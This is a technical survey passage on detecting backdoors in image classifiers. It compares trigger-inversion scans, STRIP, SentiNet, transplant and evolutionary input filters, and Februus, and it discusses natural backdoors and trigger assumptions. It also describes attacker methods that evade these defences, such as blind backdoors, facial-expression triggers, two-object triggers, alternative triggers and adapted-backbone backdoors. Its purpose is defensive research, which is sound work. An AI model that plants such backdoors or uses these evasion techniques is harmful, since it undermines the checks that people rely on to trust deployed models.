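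The team compared their method with four others on CIFAR-10, using ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of the 20 backdoored models for each kind of trigger each method detected.

| Scan | Fixed patch | Photographic filter | Warp | Different for each input | Clean models flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
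| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature-space search | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

The feature-space search classified 93% of models correctly on average, across tests that included digits and road signs. When the trigger was a fixed patch, the older scans did as well or nearly as well.

The search gives the defender a feature template (m and t) instead of a picture of the trigger. An input filter could compare each new image with this template. Wang, Mei and colleagues used the template to disable backdoors by reversing the sign of the selected features. This lowered the average attack success rate from 97% to 0.3% with almost no loss of accuracy.

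The scan's accuracy fell to 65% against an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to mix trigger features with ordinary ones. This training also lowered the model's accuracy on clean inputs to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary backdoor, and a careful buyer might notice the difference.

### Small patches that nobody planted

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest adversarial patch, meaning the smallest patch that makes a model give a chosen label, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Anyone with the weights can compute an adversarial patch for a clean classifier if the patch is allowed to be large enough. Treating a small patch as evidence of a backdoor therefore assumes that clean models have only large ones.

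An attacker can undermine the assumption that the target label has an unusually small mask by training the backdoored model to resist the patches that a scan finds. Tao, Shen and colleagues tested such an attack, called a blind backdoor. Neural Cleanse missed it, but their improved search found it.

Clean models also complicate detection, because a fixed change can force a chosen label in them just as a planted trigger would. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models that nobody was known to have tampered with and searched them for such changes, which they call natural backdoors. They found 315, with at least one in every model. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, under 1% of the image, sent 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single label. They compared it with a planted trigger five times as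 large.

The total of 315 uses a broad definition that covers many kinds of change besides patches. One of them replaces half of the image with part of another picture, which fools a classifier, as one would expect. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors and ABS found 53, all of them patches. But the patches alone undermine the assumption. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the best patch found for each model worked on 88% of images on average, and on at least 76% for every model. The average for warps was only 32%.

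The pattern probably comes from the training data. Most triggers designed to work on three models also worked on more than 70% of images in other models with different architectures but the same training set. The models had probably learned the same superficial cues. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), one natural trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an actual aeroplane, so a filter that stored this pattern would raise an alarm at aeroplanes.

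Tao, Wang and colleagues reply that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can use either. In 2019, Wang and colleagues made a similar point about labels they had wrongly flagged, which were unusually vulnerable even without a backdoor. This is a good answer for a defender who wants to know whether a model is safe to use, but it does not help one who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with it or who needs a copy of the attacker's trigger.

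*Pick your Poison* proposes using a second model to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. The defender repairs a copy of the suspect model and uses it to guide the search. A pattern that also fools the repaired copy probably exploits ordinary features, while one that fools only the original is more likely to be the planted trigger. If the repair leaves the backdoor in place, the planted trigger would fool both models and look natural.

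Requiring a pattern to work on nearly every image also helps to separate planted triggers from natural ones. With ten labels, a natural patch that works on 88% of images leaves an entropy of at least 0.53, above the threshold of 0.1125 that Harikumar and colleagues used. They reported that no patch came close to working on every image in their clean models. But a planted backdoor that works on only 95% of images would leave an entropy of at least 0.29, so the same threshold could miss it unless the search found a more effective pattern than the attacker's.

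The defender can also try to remove the natural triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on images with patches that their search generated during training. The success rate of the best natural patch fell from 95% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The trigger that replaces half of the image still worked every time.

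## How can a trigger region be found without a pattern?

A triggered input already contains the real trigger, so an input filter can work without a stored pattern and without estimating the trigger, as trigger inversion must. The filter cuts a region out of the input, pastes it onto clean images, and counts how many of them the model then gives the same label as the input. A trigger makes the model give that label to almost any image, while most ordinary objects do not.

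### Scoring a region by its effect

Let f be the model, x the input under inspection, and c₁ to c_n the clean images. The score of a region r is

s(r) = (number of images c_i for which f(c_i with region r of x pasted on) = f(x)) / n

The filter keeps the largest score and compares it with a threshold t, just as D(x) does. Only the stored pattern p is gone.

Suppose a backdoored model labels a photograph of a dog as "car" because of a sticker in one corner. The filter pastes the sticker onto 100 clean images, and the model labels 97 of them "car". A wheel in a real photograph of a car also favours the label "car", but when the filter pastes the wheel onto the same images, the model labels only 20 of them "car". Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.97 on the fraction of images labelled "car" therefore separates the sticker from the wheel. The clean images should not include cars, because the model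 would label those "car" even if the pasted region had no effect.

A smaller set of clean images is riskier. If each image independently has a 20% chance of following the wheel, there is a 0.6% chance that more than half of ten images follow it. If a filter tried 40 such regions and kept the best, more than half of the images would follow that region about 23% of the time, assuming the regions were independent. With 100 images, the risk is negligible.

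This score also reduces the mismatch between what a filter detects and what the built-in trigger detector responds to. A filter that requires 15 white pixels misses a square with 12, even if the backdoor responds to it. A transplant test uses the built-in detector itself, so if the 12-pixel square activates the backdoor in the input, it will probably do so in the clean images too.

### Two scores and a saliency map

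*SentiNet* (2018) presents a filter for any attack that fits in one part of an image and works on many images. Such attacks include adversarial patches on clean models and planted triggers.

To choose the region, the filter computes a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the input image contributed to the model's answer. It cuts out the most influential part and pastes it onto 100 clean test images. One score is the share of these images that the model then gives the same label as the input.

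A large ordinary object can also score high. A dog that fills most of a photograph will cover most of any image it is pasted onto, so the model will usually label the result "dog". The filter therefore covers the same area of each test image with a meaningless pattern, such as noise, and records the model's average confidence as another score. If the area is small, enough of the image remains visible for the model's confidence to stay high. A region is suspicious if it changes many labels while covering too little of the image to hide it.

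The defender sets the threshold by running clean images through the same procedure, plotting the two scores against each other, and fitting a curve along the highest points. The detector flags any input that lies far enough above the curve.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives average error rates for this filter that correspond to a detection rate of 94.3% and a false positive rate of 6.0%. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 inputs carried a trigger, only about one alarm in 65 would be correct. The filter also runs the model 200 extra times per input, because it pastes both the region and the meaningless pattern onto each of 100 test images.

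The method is weak on large triggers. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because a large pasted region would change few labels, but a region with a working trigger should change nearly all of them whatever its size. A more likely reason is that a large pasted trigger hides the image underneath, as a large pasted dog would, so the confidence score no longer separates the trigger from the dog.

### Five scores from 30 clean images

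In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) use 16 rectangles around the centre of the image, with heights from 10% to 90% of the image's height, rather than searching for the trigger. They paste the contents of these rectangles in both directions.

| Score | Change | Share that the filter records |
|---|---|---|
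| Robustness | Centre of the input onto clean images | Clean images that take the input's label |
| Weakness | Centre of the input onto clean images | Clean images that keep their own label |
| Sensitivity | Centre of clean images onto the input | Copies of the input that keep its label |
| Inverse sensitivity | Centre of clean images onto the input | Copies of the input that take the clean image's label |
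| Noise invariance | Random noise over the whole input | Noisy copies that keep the input's label |

Robustness, the transplant score from the example, fails if the trigger lies in a corner, because no central rectangle contains it. Sensitivity covers that case. If the filter replaces nearly all of the input and the attacker's label remains, something near the edge must be causing it.

Weakness helps with backdoors that have no single target label. In one test, the backdoor added one to every digit, so a triggered 3 became a 4 and a triggered 7 became an 8. Adding this trigger to clean images changes their labels, but not all to the same one. When Fu and colleagues added regions that reached into the bottom-right corner, a random triggered image scored as more suspicious than a random clean one 97% of the time using weakness alone. Noise invariance is meant for triggers spread over the whole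 image, which no rectangle can isolate.

Each score has 16 values, one for each rectangle or noise level. A separate novelty detector for each score measures how far its values are from those of 30 clean images. It uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Another detector combines the five results into a final confidence that the input is clean.

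The filter raises an alarm if that confidence is below μ − hσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the 30 clean images. The defender tries several values of h on another 100 clean images and picks one with an acceptable false positive rate. The filter needs only the model's output labels, not its weights or probabilities.

Across 15 backdoors, the detection rate ranged from 87.1% to 100% and averaged 95%. The false positive rate averaged 3.6% but ranged from 0.8% to 11.2%, so choosing h on 100 images did not control this rate well. The lowest detection rate and the highest false positive rate both came from a trigger that slightly warps CIFAR-10 images.

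Some of the missed triggers were harmless. When the trigger was lipstick on a face, the filter missed 11.3% of triggered images, but only 2.9% of triggered images both passed the filter and received the attacker's label. On a digit classifier with no backdoor, the filter lowered accuracy from 98.95% to 95.86%.

### An evolutionary search for the region

Fixed rectangles cannot show exactly where the trigger is. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, search for the smallest rectangle with a strong effect. They use a saliency map only to choose a rough area to search. Within it, they start with 40 random rectangles and score each rectangle u by its fitness:

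fitness(u) = 1000 · flag(u) + 1000 · flips(u) − area(u)² / S

Here flag(u) is 1 if filling the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the input's label, and 0 otherwise. The term flips(u) is the transplant score on ten clean images, area(u) is the rectangle's area in pixels, and S is the area of the whole image.

The search makes a new rectangle by taking an existing one and adding 0.3 times the difference between two others. It then mixes the position and size of the old and new versions at random, and keeps the result only if it has a higher fitness. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the best fitness stops improving for about ten generations.

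If covering a 2-by-2 sticker on a 32-by-32-pixel road-sign image changes the image's label, and pasting the sticker onto ten clean images changes all of their labels, the sticker's fitness is 2,000 − 4²/1,024, or just under 2,000. A 16-by-16 rectangle that contains the sticker scores 1,936. A 10-by-10 rectangle around an ordinary feature that changes the labels of two of the ten images scores at most 1,190.

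On a 224-by-224 image, the area term gives any rectangle covering more than 20% of the image a negative fitness, even if the rectangle passes both tests perfectly. On a 32-by-32 image, the area term is never large enough to do this. Zhou and colleagues treat an input as clean when its best fitness is below zero, so their filter could miss very large triggers at the higher resolution.

The filter flags an input if the best rectangle found in the search changes the model's prediction on more than half of the ten clean images. Zhou and colleagues chose this threshold in advance, then confirmed that clean inputs fell well below it and triggered inputs well above it. They report attack success rate and clean accuracy after filtering instead of detection and false positive rates. The attack success rate fell from at least 99% to 0% on two models and 0.7% on a third. Clean accuracy fell by at most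 0.75 percentage points, so if they counted each flagged clean image as an error, the filter flagged fewer than 1% of the clean images that the model had classified correctly.

The filter also worked against triggers of random size, which succeeded on 0.4% of images, and against two or three triggers in one image, which never succeeded. Using several triggers defeats the flag test, because covering one leaves the others active. The transplant test still works because any one of them is enough to change the model's prediction for a clean image.

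### Blending whole images

STRIP, the filter that Gao and colleagues developed, does not look for a region. It blends the whole input with N different clean images, so that both show through, and gives each blend to the model. If the trigger survives, the model is confident of the attacker's label every time. Blends of two clean images usually leave it unsure. The score is the average entropy of the predictions:

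H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_{n,i} log₂ y_{n,i}

where y_{n,i} is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. A low H raises an alarm.

The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not how much the labels vary between blends. H would be 0 if the model confidently gave ten blends ten different labels, and also if it confidently gave all ten the attacker's label. Out of a possible 3.32, H averaged about 0.2 for clean handwritten digits and about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 images, so the gap between clean and triggered inputs is smaller for digits.

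To set the threshold, the defender computes the entropy H for clean images, fits a normal distribution, and uses a low percentile of that distribution. In one CIFAR-10 test the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. This method needs fewer clean images than conformal calibration but depends on how well the normal distribution fits the tail. On digits, a 0.05% target gives a negative threshold, and since entropy is never negative, the filter would never flag an image.

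At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five tests, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. In the fifth, which used a small square on digits, it missed 1.85%, although the paper's text gives the miss rate as always under 1%. STRIP also worked on large triggers. Images with a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image had lower entropies than any clean image, though the gap was tiny (0.0024 against 0.0035).

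### Why blending fails for some triggers

Blending, unlike pasting, changes the trigger's pixels. With equal weights, a white square blended with a black background turns mid-grey. A loose built-in detector may still respond to the grey square, but a strict one will not. For example, the checkerboard recogniser of Bober-Irizar and colleagues barely responds to white pixels blended equally with mid-grey. STRIP would probably miss that backdoor, because blended copies of a triggered image would no longer activate it.

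Fu and colleagues tested STRIP and their own filter on the same 15 backdoors. They measured how often each filter rated a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger | STRIP | Five scores |
|---|---|---|
| White box on road signs | 93% | 97% |
| Two shapes that must appear together | 97% | 97% |
| Sunglasses on faces | 92% | 99% |
| Trigger that adds one to each digit | 46% | 94% |
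| Photographic filter | 40% | 93% |
| Slight warp, CIFAR-10 | 51% | 92% |
| Slight warp, road signs | 42% | 99% |

STRIP did no better than guessing on the last four. Blending changes the form of a warp or a photographic filter, and the trigger that adds one to each digit gives a label that depends on the digit beneath it.

A trigger that works only on some classes causes a similar problem. Gao and colleagues planted one that succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered image with one from outside the chosen classes can therefore lose the attacker's label. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold.

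An attacker can also train the model to make uncertain predictions on blended triggers. In a test of this attack, clean and triggered inputs had similar entropies, and the backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered images. But the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, which a defender would probably notice when setting the threshold.

### Removing the region

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe's *Februus* (2020) cuts the most influential region out of every input, fills the hole with a generative network, and classifies the repaired image, without flagging any inputs as suspicious. The defender has to set a threshold on the saliency map, which determines how much of the image to remove. Too high a threshold leaves part of the trigger in the image, while too low a threshold means the network must generate much of a clean image.

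Zhou and colleagues ran Februus, STRIP and their own filter on three backdoored models. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy.

| Defence | Road signs, 2-by-2 yellow block | Faces, trigger computed from the model | Faces, round flag at random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2%, 99.97% | 100%, 95.5% | 99.4%, 93.3% |
| STRIP | 55.0%, 77.7% | 0.2%, 95.5% | 15.6%, 89.1% |
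| Februus | 0.5%, 77.0% | 92.8%, 89.6% | 3.5%, 75.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 0%, 99.97% | 0%, 94.8% | 0.7%, 93.1% |

Februus failed on the computed trigger because the saliency map highlighted only part of it, and the rest still activated the backdoor. On the other two models, Februus stopped most attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points.

The STRIP result on road signs is hard to reconcile with the original tests, in which STRIP made no errors on a model of the same type. Zhou and colleagues explain the result by saying that blending damages the tiny trigger. That could explain the missed triggers, but not the 22-point loss of clean accuracy, since a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate should lower it by about one point. Their threshold was probably unsuitable for this model. They also designed the winning method, so the size of its lead deserves some caution.

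### Cost and errors compared with matching

Sliding a 4-by-4 pattern over a 32-by-32 colour image takes about 40,000 multiplications. One run of ResNet20, the small network used in the road-sign tests, takes about 40 million, and a filter without a pattern needs many runs. Gao and colleagues measured 6.0 milliseconds for a group of ten images on an old graphics card. The times below assume that speed for every run.

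| Filter | Extra model runs per input | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP with 10 blends | 10 | 6 milliseconds |
| Five scores | 1,440 | 0.9 seconds |
| Evolutionary search, 11 generations | 4,840 | 3 seconds |
| Evolutionary search, 100 generations | 44,000 | 27 seconds |

The five-score filter needs 1,440 runs because it alters the image in three ways, each with 16 settings and 30 examples. The evolutionary search needs 440 runs per generation, 11 for each of its 40 rectangles, and Zhou and colleagues show one search that finished after 11 generations. Modern hardware would make these methods much faster, but their relative speeds would stay about the same. A defender could also run a quick check on every input and the full test only on suspicious ones, as Kou and colleagues do for phone agents.

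Matching and transplant tests also make different errors. A filter that matches a white square will flag a white lorry, but a transplant test will flag it only if its paint changes the labels of other images. The transplant test's false alarms come from ordinary objects that strongly influence the model. A transplant test will also usually miss a damaged trigger that no longer activates the backdoor, though matching can catch it. The miss does no immediate harm but leaves the defender unaware of the attempt.

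A defender can use a transplant test and a matching filter together, because the first triggered input that the test catches supplies the pattern the filter needs. Zhou and colleagues store the rectangles they extract and use them to retrain the model to ignore the trigger. With two clean images per class, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% on all three models, while repairs based on Neural Cleanse's recovered triggers left it at 7.6% and 6.5% on the two face models. A matching filter could use the same rectangle to catch later copies of the trigger with a tiny fraction of the computation.

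## What must be true of the trigger for matching to work?

A rectangle cut from one triggered input helps a defender only if the attacker's later inputs resemble it. Matching depends on seven assumptions about the trigger, and each supports a particular part of the detector:

1. The trigger looks the same on every input. Otherwise there is no single pattern p to store.
2. The trigger occupies one small region. Cutting the input into regions and keeping the largest score works badly for a trigger that covers everything thinly.
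3. The trigger is visible in the numbers that the detector scores, whether these are pixels or features.
4. The trigger is rare in clean data. Otherwise no threshold separates clean inputs from triggered ones.
5. The trigger arrives whole. A damaged copy may score below the threshold.
6. The stored pattern covers everything that activates the backdoor. Otherwise an attacker can use an input that the detector does not match.
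7. The trigger activates the backdoor on its own. The matching steps do not need this, but trigger inversion and transplant tests do, and the defender usually gets the pattern from one of them.

### Position, noise and missing parts

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, measured how much a trigger can change and still work. They planted backdoors in nine image classifiers, using ordinary objects such as a butterfly, a rainbow, a tennis ball and a pair of sunglasses as triggers. The position of the objects varied across the poisoned training images. In the test images, a program pasted each object at a random position, except for the sunglasses, which the team placed on faces by hand. The classifiers gave the attacker's label to between 84.0% and 99.3% of the triggered images. Xiang and colleagues use the term spatial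 invariance for a trigger's ability to work in different positions.

A backdoor has this property only if the classifier learns it from the training images. The team trained another classifier with the butterfly always in the bottom-left corner, then tested it on 1,000 images for each of four placements.

| Position of the butterfly in the test images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
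| One pixel higher | 47.8% |
| One pixel to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

A filter that searches every window finds the butterfly in all four cases, so it also raises alarms for butterflies that don't activate the backdoor. A defender who knew the trigger's position was fixed could check a single window and avoid most accidental matches. But an attacker who uses a real object can't position it with pixel accuracy, so a physical trigger will probably work in many positions.

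The team also tested the original nine classifiers on triggers damaged by adding random noise to the object or keeping only its central part. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column is a rough calculation of the normalised cross-correlation between the damaged trigger and an intact pattern. It assumes a pattern of evenly spread random brightness values, on a background of similar brightness and contrast.

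| Change to the trigger | Lowest success rate | Average of nine | Highest | Approximate matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 94.5% | 99.3% | 1 |
| Noise with variance 0.01 | 62.4% | 86.1% | 98.1% | 0.9 |
| Noise with variance 0.25 | 38.0% | 68.3% | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 23.6% | 61.6% | 99.0% | 0.3 |
| Central 64% kept | 40.0% | 74.1% | 96.0% | 0.64 |
| Central 36% kept | 20.7% | 45.9% | 73.2% | 0.36 |

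A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore miss many inputs that still activate the backdoor. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the number of accidental matches depends on how much damage to the trigger the defender wants to tolerate. For example, suppose the trigger is a black-and-white pattern of 10 by 10 pixels in a 128-by-128 image of random black and white pixels. If 64% of the trigger survives and the rest is random, about 18 pixels will be wrong. Allowing 18 mismatches catches slightly more than half of such triggers and produces almost no accidental matches. If only 36% survives, about 32 pixels will be wrong, and allowing 32 mismatches produces nearly three accidental matches per clean image.

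Xiang and colleagues also tried a check that blurs each input image slightly and raises an alarm if the classifier's label changes. Blurring with an averaging filter changed the label of 71.4% of images with the rainbow trigger, but only 4.0% of those with the tennis ball. It also changed the label of 6.4% to 28.6% of clean images, depending on the classifier. For two of the nine backdoors, the check flagged clean images more often than triggered ones.

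### Size, colour and rarity

An attacker who poisons training data cannot use just any mark as a trigger. For *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored classifiers to find out which triggers work. Most of the classifiers were backdoored with square patches in three sizes, three colours and five positions. The attacker altered between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. The classifiers started from pretrained weights, and in most of them only a small part could change during training.

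The size of the trigger patch affected the attack's success more than the number of poisoned images did. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, with a black patch and 1% of the images poisoned, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate from 40% to over 90%. The images had been enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels, so the larger patch was about 10 pixels wide. A larger patch makes accidental matches rarer only if its pattern has some structure, which a plain square lacks.

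No position or colour worked best in every case. On TinyImageNet, patches worked in the middle of the image but mostly failed in the corners. On digits and CIFAR-10, small patches did better in the corners, perhaps because the digit or object fills the middle.

The digit images also provide some evidence that triggers have to be rare. Black patches in the corners rarely worked as triggers, because the corners of clean digit images are already black. The same black corner appears in training with many different labels, so the network cannot learn to associate it with one of them. A poisoned backdoor therefore needs a trigger that is uncommon in the training data, which helps the defender.

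A mark that is rare in the training data may be common where the filter runs, as a white square would be on a road with many white lorries. The defender therefore needs calibration images from the place of use. If the trigger is common there, raising the threshold will not help, and the defender needs evidence beyond resemblance, such as a transplant test on each match.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

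A blended trigger breaks the assumption of one small region but keeps a fixed pattern. The detector can treat the whole image as a single region and compare it with the whole pattern. Suppose that a triggered image is 80% photograph and 20% pattern, and that the two have equal contrast and nothing in common. Their normalised cross-correlation with the pattern then averages

0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.24

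Clean images score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√k, where k is the number of independent brightness values in the image. If all 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.03, and a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would catch practically every triggered image. But neighbouring pixels are far from independent. If k is only 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the same filter catches about a quarter of them.

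Frequency analysis can recover some of this loss. The Fourier transform of a blended image is the weighted sum of the transforms of the photograph and the pattern. A pattern with a lot of fine detail therefore adds energy at high frequencies, where most photographs have little. False alarms would come from photographs of gravel, fabric or printed text, and from sharpened images. The method helps less with a smooth pattern, because the pattern's energy is at low frequencies, where the photograph's own energy dominates.

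The pixel changes that a warp makes vary from image to image. A warp moves each part of the image by a small distance, so the change at a pixel is roughly the distance moved times the local slope in brightness. The same warp changes almost nothing in a clear sky and a great deal along the edge of a roof. If a defender subtracted a clean image from its warped copy and stored the difference, the stored pattern would mostly show the edges in that one photograph.

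Other triggers come from a generator that computes a different change for each image. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues tested one called SSBA, which hides a string of text in each image as a faint disturbance. They also tested the warp attack WaNet. Both needed more poisoned data than patches did. At the highest poisoning rate, the best success rate was 90% for SSBA, 59% for WaNet and 99% for patches. At the lowest poisoning rate, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. These figures come from classifiers with mostly frozen weights, and the attacks may do better when the attacker controls the whole training process.

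Trigger inversion gives a defender little to match against for these attacks. The team ran Neural Cleanse on four classifiers per attack. Neural Cleanse flagged two of the WaNet models but identified the wrong target label in both, and it flagged three of the SSBA models but reported extra labels besides the right one. Even for patch triggers, it found the right label in only two of the four models.

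The usual fix is to score features instead of pixels. The feature-space search by Wang, Mei and colleagues detected nearly all backdoors that use warps or input-specific triggers, but it scans models rather than inputs. An input filter using the same features would still need its own threshold, and some clean images may produce those features by chance.

### Face filters and expressions

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) uses changes to a face as triggers. Some come from FaceApp, a phone app whose filters make a person look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. Others are natural expressions, namely a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth.

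These triggers have a clear meaning to a person but no fixed pixel pattern. A filter that ages a face adds wrinkles where that face would have them, and smiles differ from person to person. The change also spreads over much of the image. Sarkar and colleagues chose such triggers because Neural Cleanse and similar scans look for small patches, and report that their triggers evaded the defences they tried.

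A defender can replace the stored picture with a trained smile detector, which would recognise the trigger well. But smiles are common. If 40% of a website's profile photographs show a smile, even a perfect smile detector raises a false alarm on 40% of clean inputs. Changing the threshold will not help, because those photographs do contain smiles.

The attacker also needs the trigger to be rare in normal use. To make a facial expression the trigger, the attacker trains the network on expressionless faces with the right names and on faces with the chosen expression under the target's name. This suits an automated passport gate, where people are supposed to keep a neutral face. If the trigger were a smile, the same network would give everyone who smiled in ordinary photographs the same name, and its owner would soon notice. A detector that flags smiles would also raise far fewer false alarms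 at a passport gate than on ordinary photographs.

### Two objects at once

An attacker can turn a common object into a rare trigger by requiring a second object alongside it. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, ten of the backdoored networks respond only when a face has two accessories, for example a red hat and a blue bow tie. The networks learn from their training images to classify a face normally if it has only one of the two.

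A filter that stores only the hat would flag everybody who wears a similar one. If the defender knows both objects, a better score is the smaller of their two best matches:

s(x) = min(max over r of s(x_r, p₁), max over r of s(x_r, p₂))

If 2% of clean faces have a matching hat and 2% have a matching bow tie, and the two are independent, a rule that requires both flags 0.04% of clean faces. The true figure could be higher because people choose clothes that go together. The rule also misses the trigger whenever it misses either object. If each object is detected 90% of the time, again independently, the rule catches 81% of triggers.

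Finding both objects is harder. The method in the paper estimates a raw trigger, splits it into clusters of pixels, and then looks for a real object that fits each cluster. The recovered pairs activated the backdoor on 88.6% of images on average, compared with 49.4% for a search that tried pairs without an estimate. Their overlap with the true positions was 0.89. But the correct types and colours were among the top five candidates in only 20% of the networks. A filter that stored the recovered pair might therefore check images for the wrong hat, even though that hat also activates the backdoor.

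Such flexibility also makes the paper's model scan flag clean networks. At the threshold the paper reports, the scan flagged half of them, while detecting 94% of backdoored networks. The test used ten networks of each kind, so both figures are rough, and 94% cannot be a simple count. The paper argues that the flagged clean networks have accidental backdoors, like the natural ones that Tao, Wang and colleagues found in other clean models.

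A transplant test has trouble with a two-object trigger for a different reason. A rectangle that holds only the hat will not change any labels, and one that holds both the hat and the bow tie also holds most of the face. Pasting the larger rectangle onto another person's picture would replace that person's face, so a clean input would score highly too.

### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

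Patterns recovered by trigger inversion often differ from the attacker's trigger and still work. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) generalize from this by comparing a backdoored network to a hash function, which converts a huge number of possible inputs into far fewer outputs. Designers of cryptographic hash functions try to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. Nobody designs a backdoor that way, so many different inputs, which the paper calls alternative triggers, might reach the region of feature space that produces the attacker's label.

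To look for such inputs, the team planted backdoors in two kinds of network on three sets of images. They used four triggers, namely a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, a faint picture of Hello Kitty, a warp, and a trigger computed for each input. They then measured how the original trigger moves the network's 512 final features:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Here μ_clean is the average feature vector of correctly classified clean images, and μ_trig is the average for the same images with the trigger. The unit vector d gives the direction of the shift.

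They tested this direction on 100 images and the white-square backdoor by editing the features instead of the pixels. With no shift, the network gave the target class an average probability of about 7%. Moving the features 60% of the usual distance along d raised it to about 90%, and the full distance brought it close to 100%.

Next, they searched for a small change to each image that produces the target label and moves the features along d. No pixel could change by more than 32/255, or about an eighth of the brightness range. The table gives success rates for one network on CIFAR-10. Its last column is for an ordinary adversarial search, which optimizes for the target label without using d.

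| Planted trigger | Original trigger | Search guided by d | Search without d |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Faint picture | 84.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Warp | 60.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Different for each input | 88.3% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The searched changes also survived repairs that disabled the original trigger. After a repair called BAN, the original triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images, while newly computed changes worked on 74% to 87%. After another, NAD, the figures were 8% to 10% and 63% to 85%. The paper's introduction reports a success rate above 90% after defences, higher than any result in these two tests. The team also retrained networks to give correct labels despite the original trigger. This stopped most of the original triggers, but the searched changes often kept working.

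These results are weaker evidence for the claim than they appear. Classifiers without a backdoor are also vulnerable to small changes computed for a particular image, and the paper does not run its search on clean models, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from the backdoor. The search without d did at least as well in every row of the table, which suggests that much of the success may come from this ordinary vulnerability.

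The paper responds that its guided search follows the backdoor's own direction, d. The guided changes did align better with d, as expected, since the search rewards alignment. But d points towards the target class, and a genuine picture of that class may also have features that lie in this direction, so moving along d does not prove that a change uses the backdoor. The abstract also claims a theoretical proof, but the paper gives an informal argument that assumes how the features move.

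The changes found by search also differ from the triggers attackers normally use. Each works on one image and requires access to the network to compute, whereas a sticker works on any road sign. Abad, Franch and colleagues acknowledge that a single change that worked on many images would be the strongest evidence, and they leave finding one to future work. The patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered from the two Trojan models are better evidence that fixed alternatives exist.

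A filter built on one pattern cannot detect either kind. If it stores a white square, an image with faint changes to every pixel gets about the same score as a clean photograph. The paper argues that input filters fail against alternative triggers by design, but it does not test any. The argument is right for a filter that matches the original pixels, but less clear for STRIP or a transplant test, which react to an input's effect on the network.

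One fix is to store several patterns, such as all those found by repeated runs of trigger inversion. With ten patterns, the defender may have to limit each one to a false positive rate of 0.1% to keep the total at 1%. In the bell-curve example, that lowers the detection rate for each pattern from 75% to 46%. The loss is smaller when several patterns cause false alarms on the same clean images.

Another repair is to score each input by how far its features lie along d, using a recovered trigger if the original is unknown. This could catch triggers that share no pixels with the stored one. Most false alarms would probably be genuine members of the target class. If that class makes up a tenth of all inputs and accounts for every false alarm, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% means the filter flags 10% of the class. A defender should therefore calibrate the threshold on clean images that the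 model assigns to the target class.

### A backdoor that needs an adapted model

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *BadBone* that the trigger cannot activate their backdoor on its own. The attacker supplies a backbone, a general-purpose model that other people adapt to their own tasks. The victim adapts it by visual prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a prompt, here a 30-pixel-wide border of pixel values added to every image. The victim also assigns some of the backbone's old labels to the new classes. The attacker does not control the victim's prompt, so the attacker trains the backbone with a simulated one.

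The trigger is a white patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the bottom-right corner of a 224-by-224 image. In models adapted from a backdoored ResNet50, a common image network, the patch produced the target label on 98.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs, 99.2% of house numbers and 96.9% of satellite images. In models adapted from a clean backbone, it produced that label between 10.7% and 23.0% of the time.

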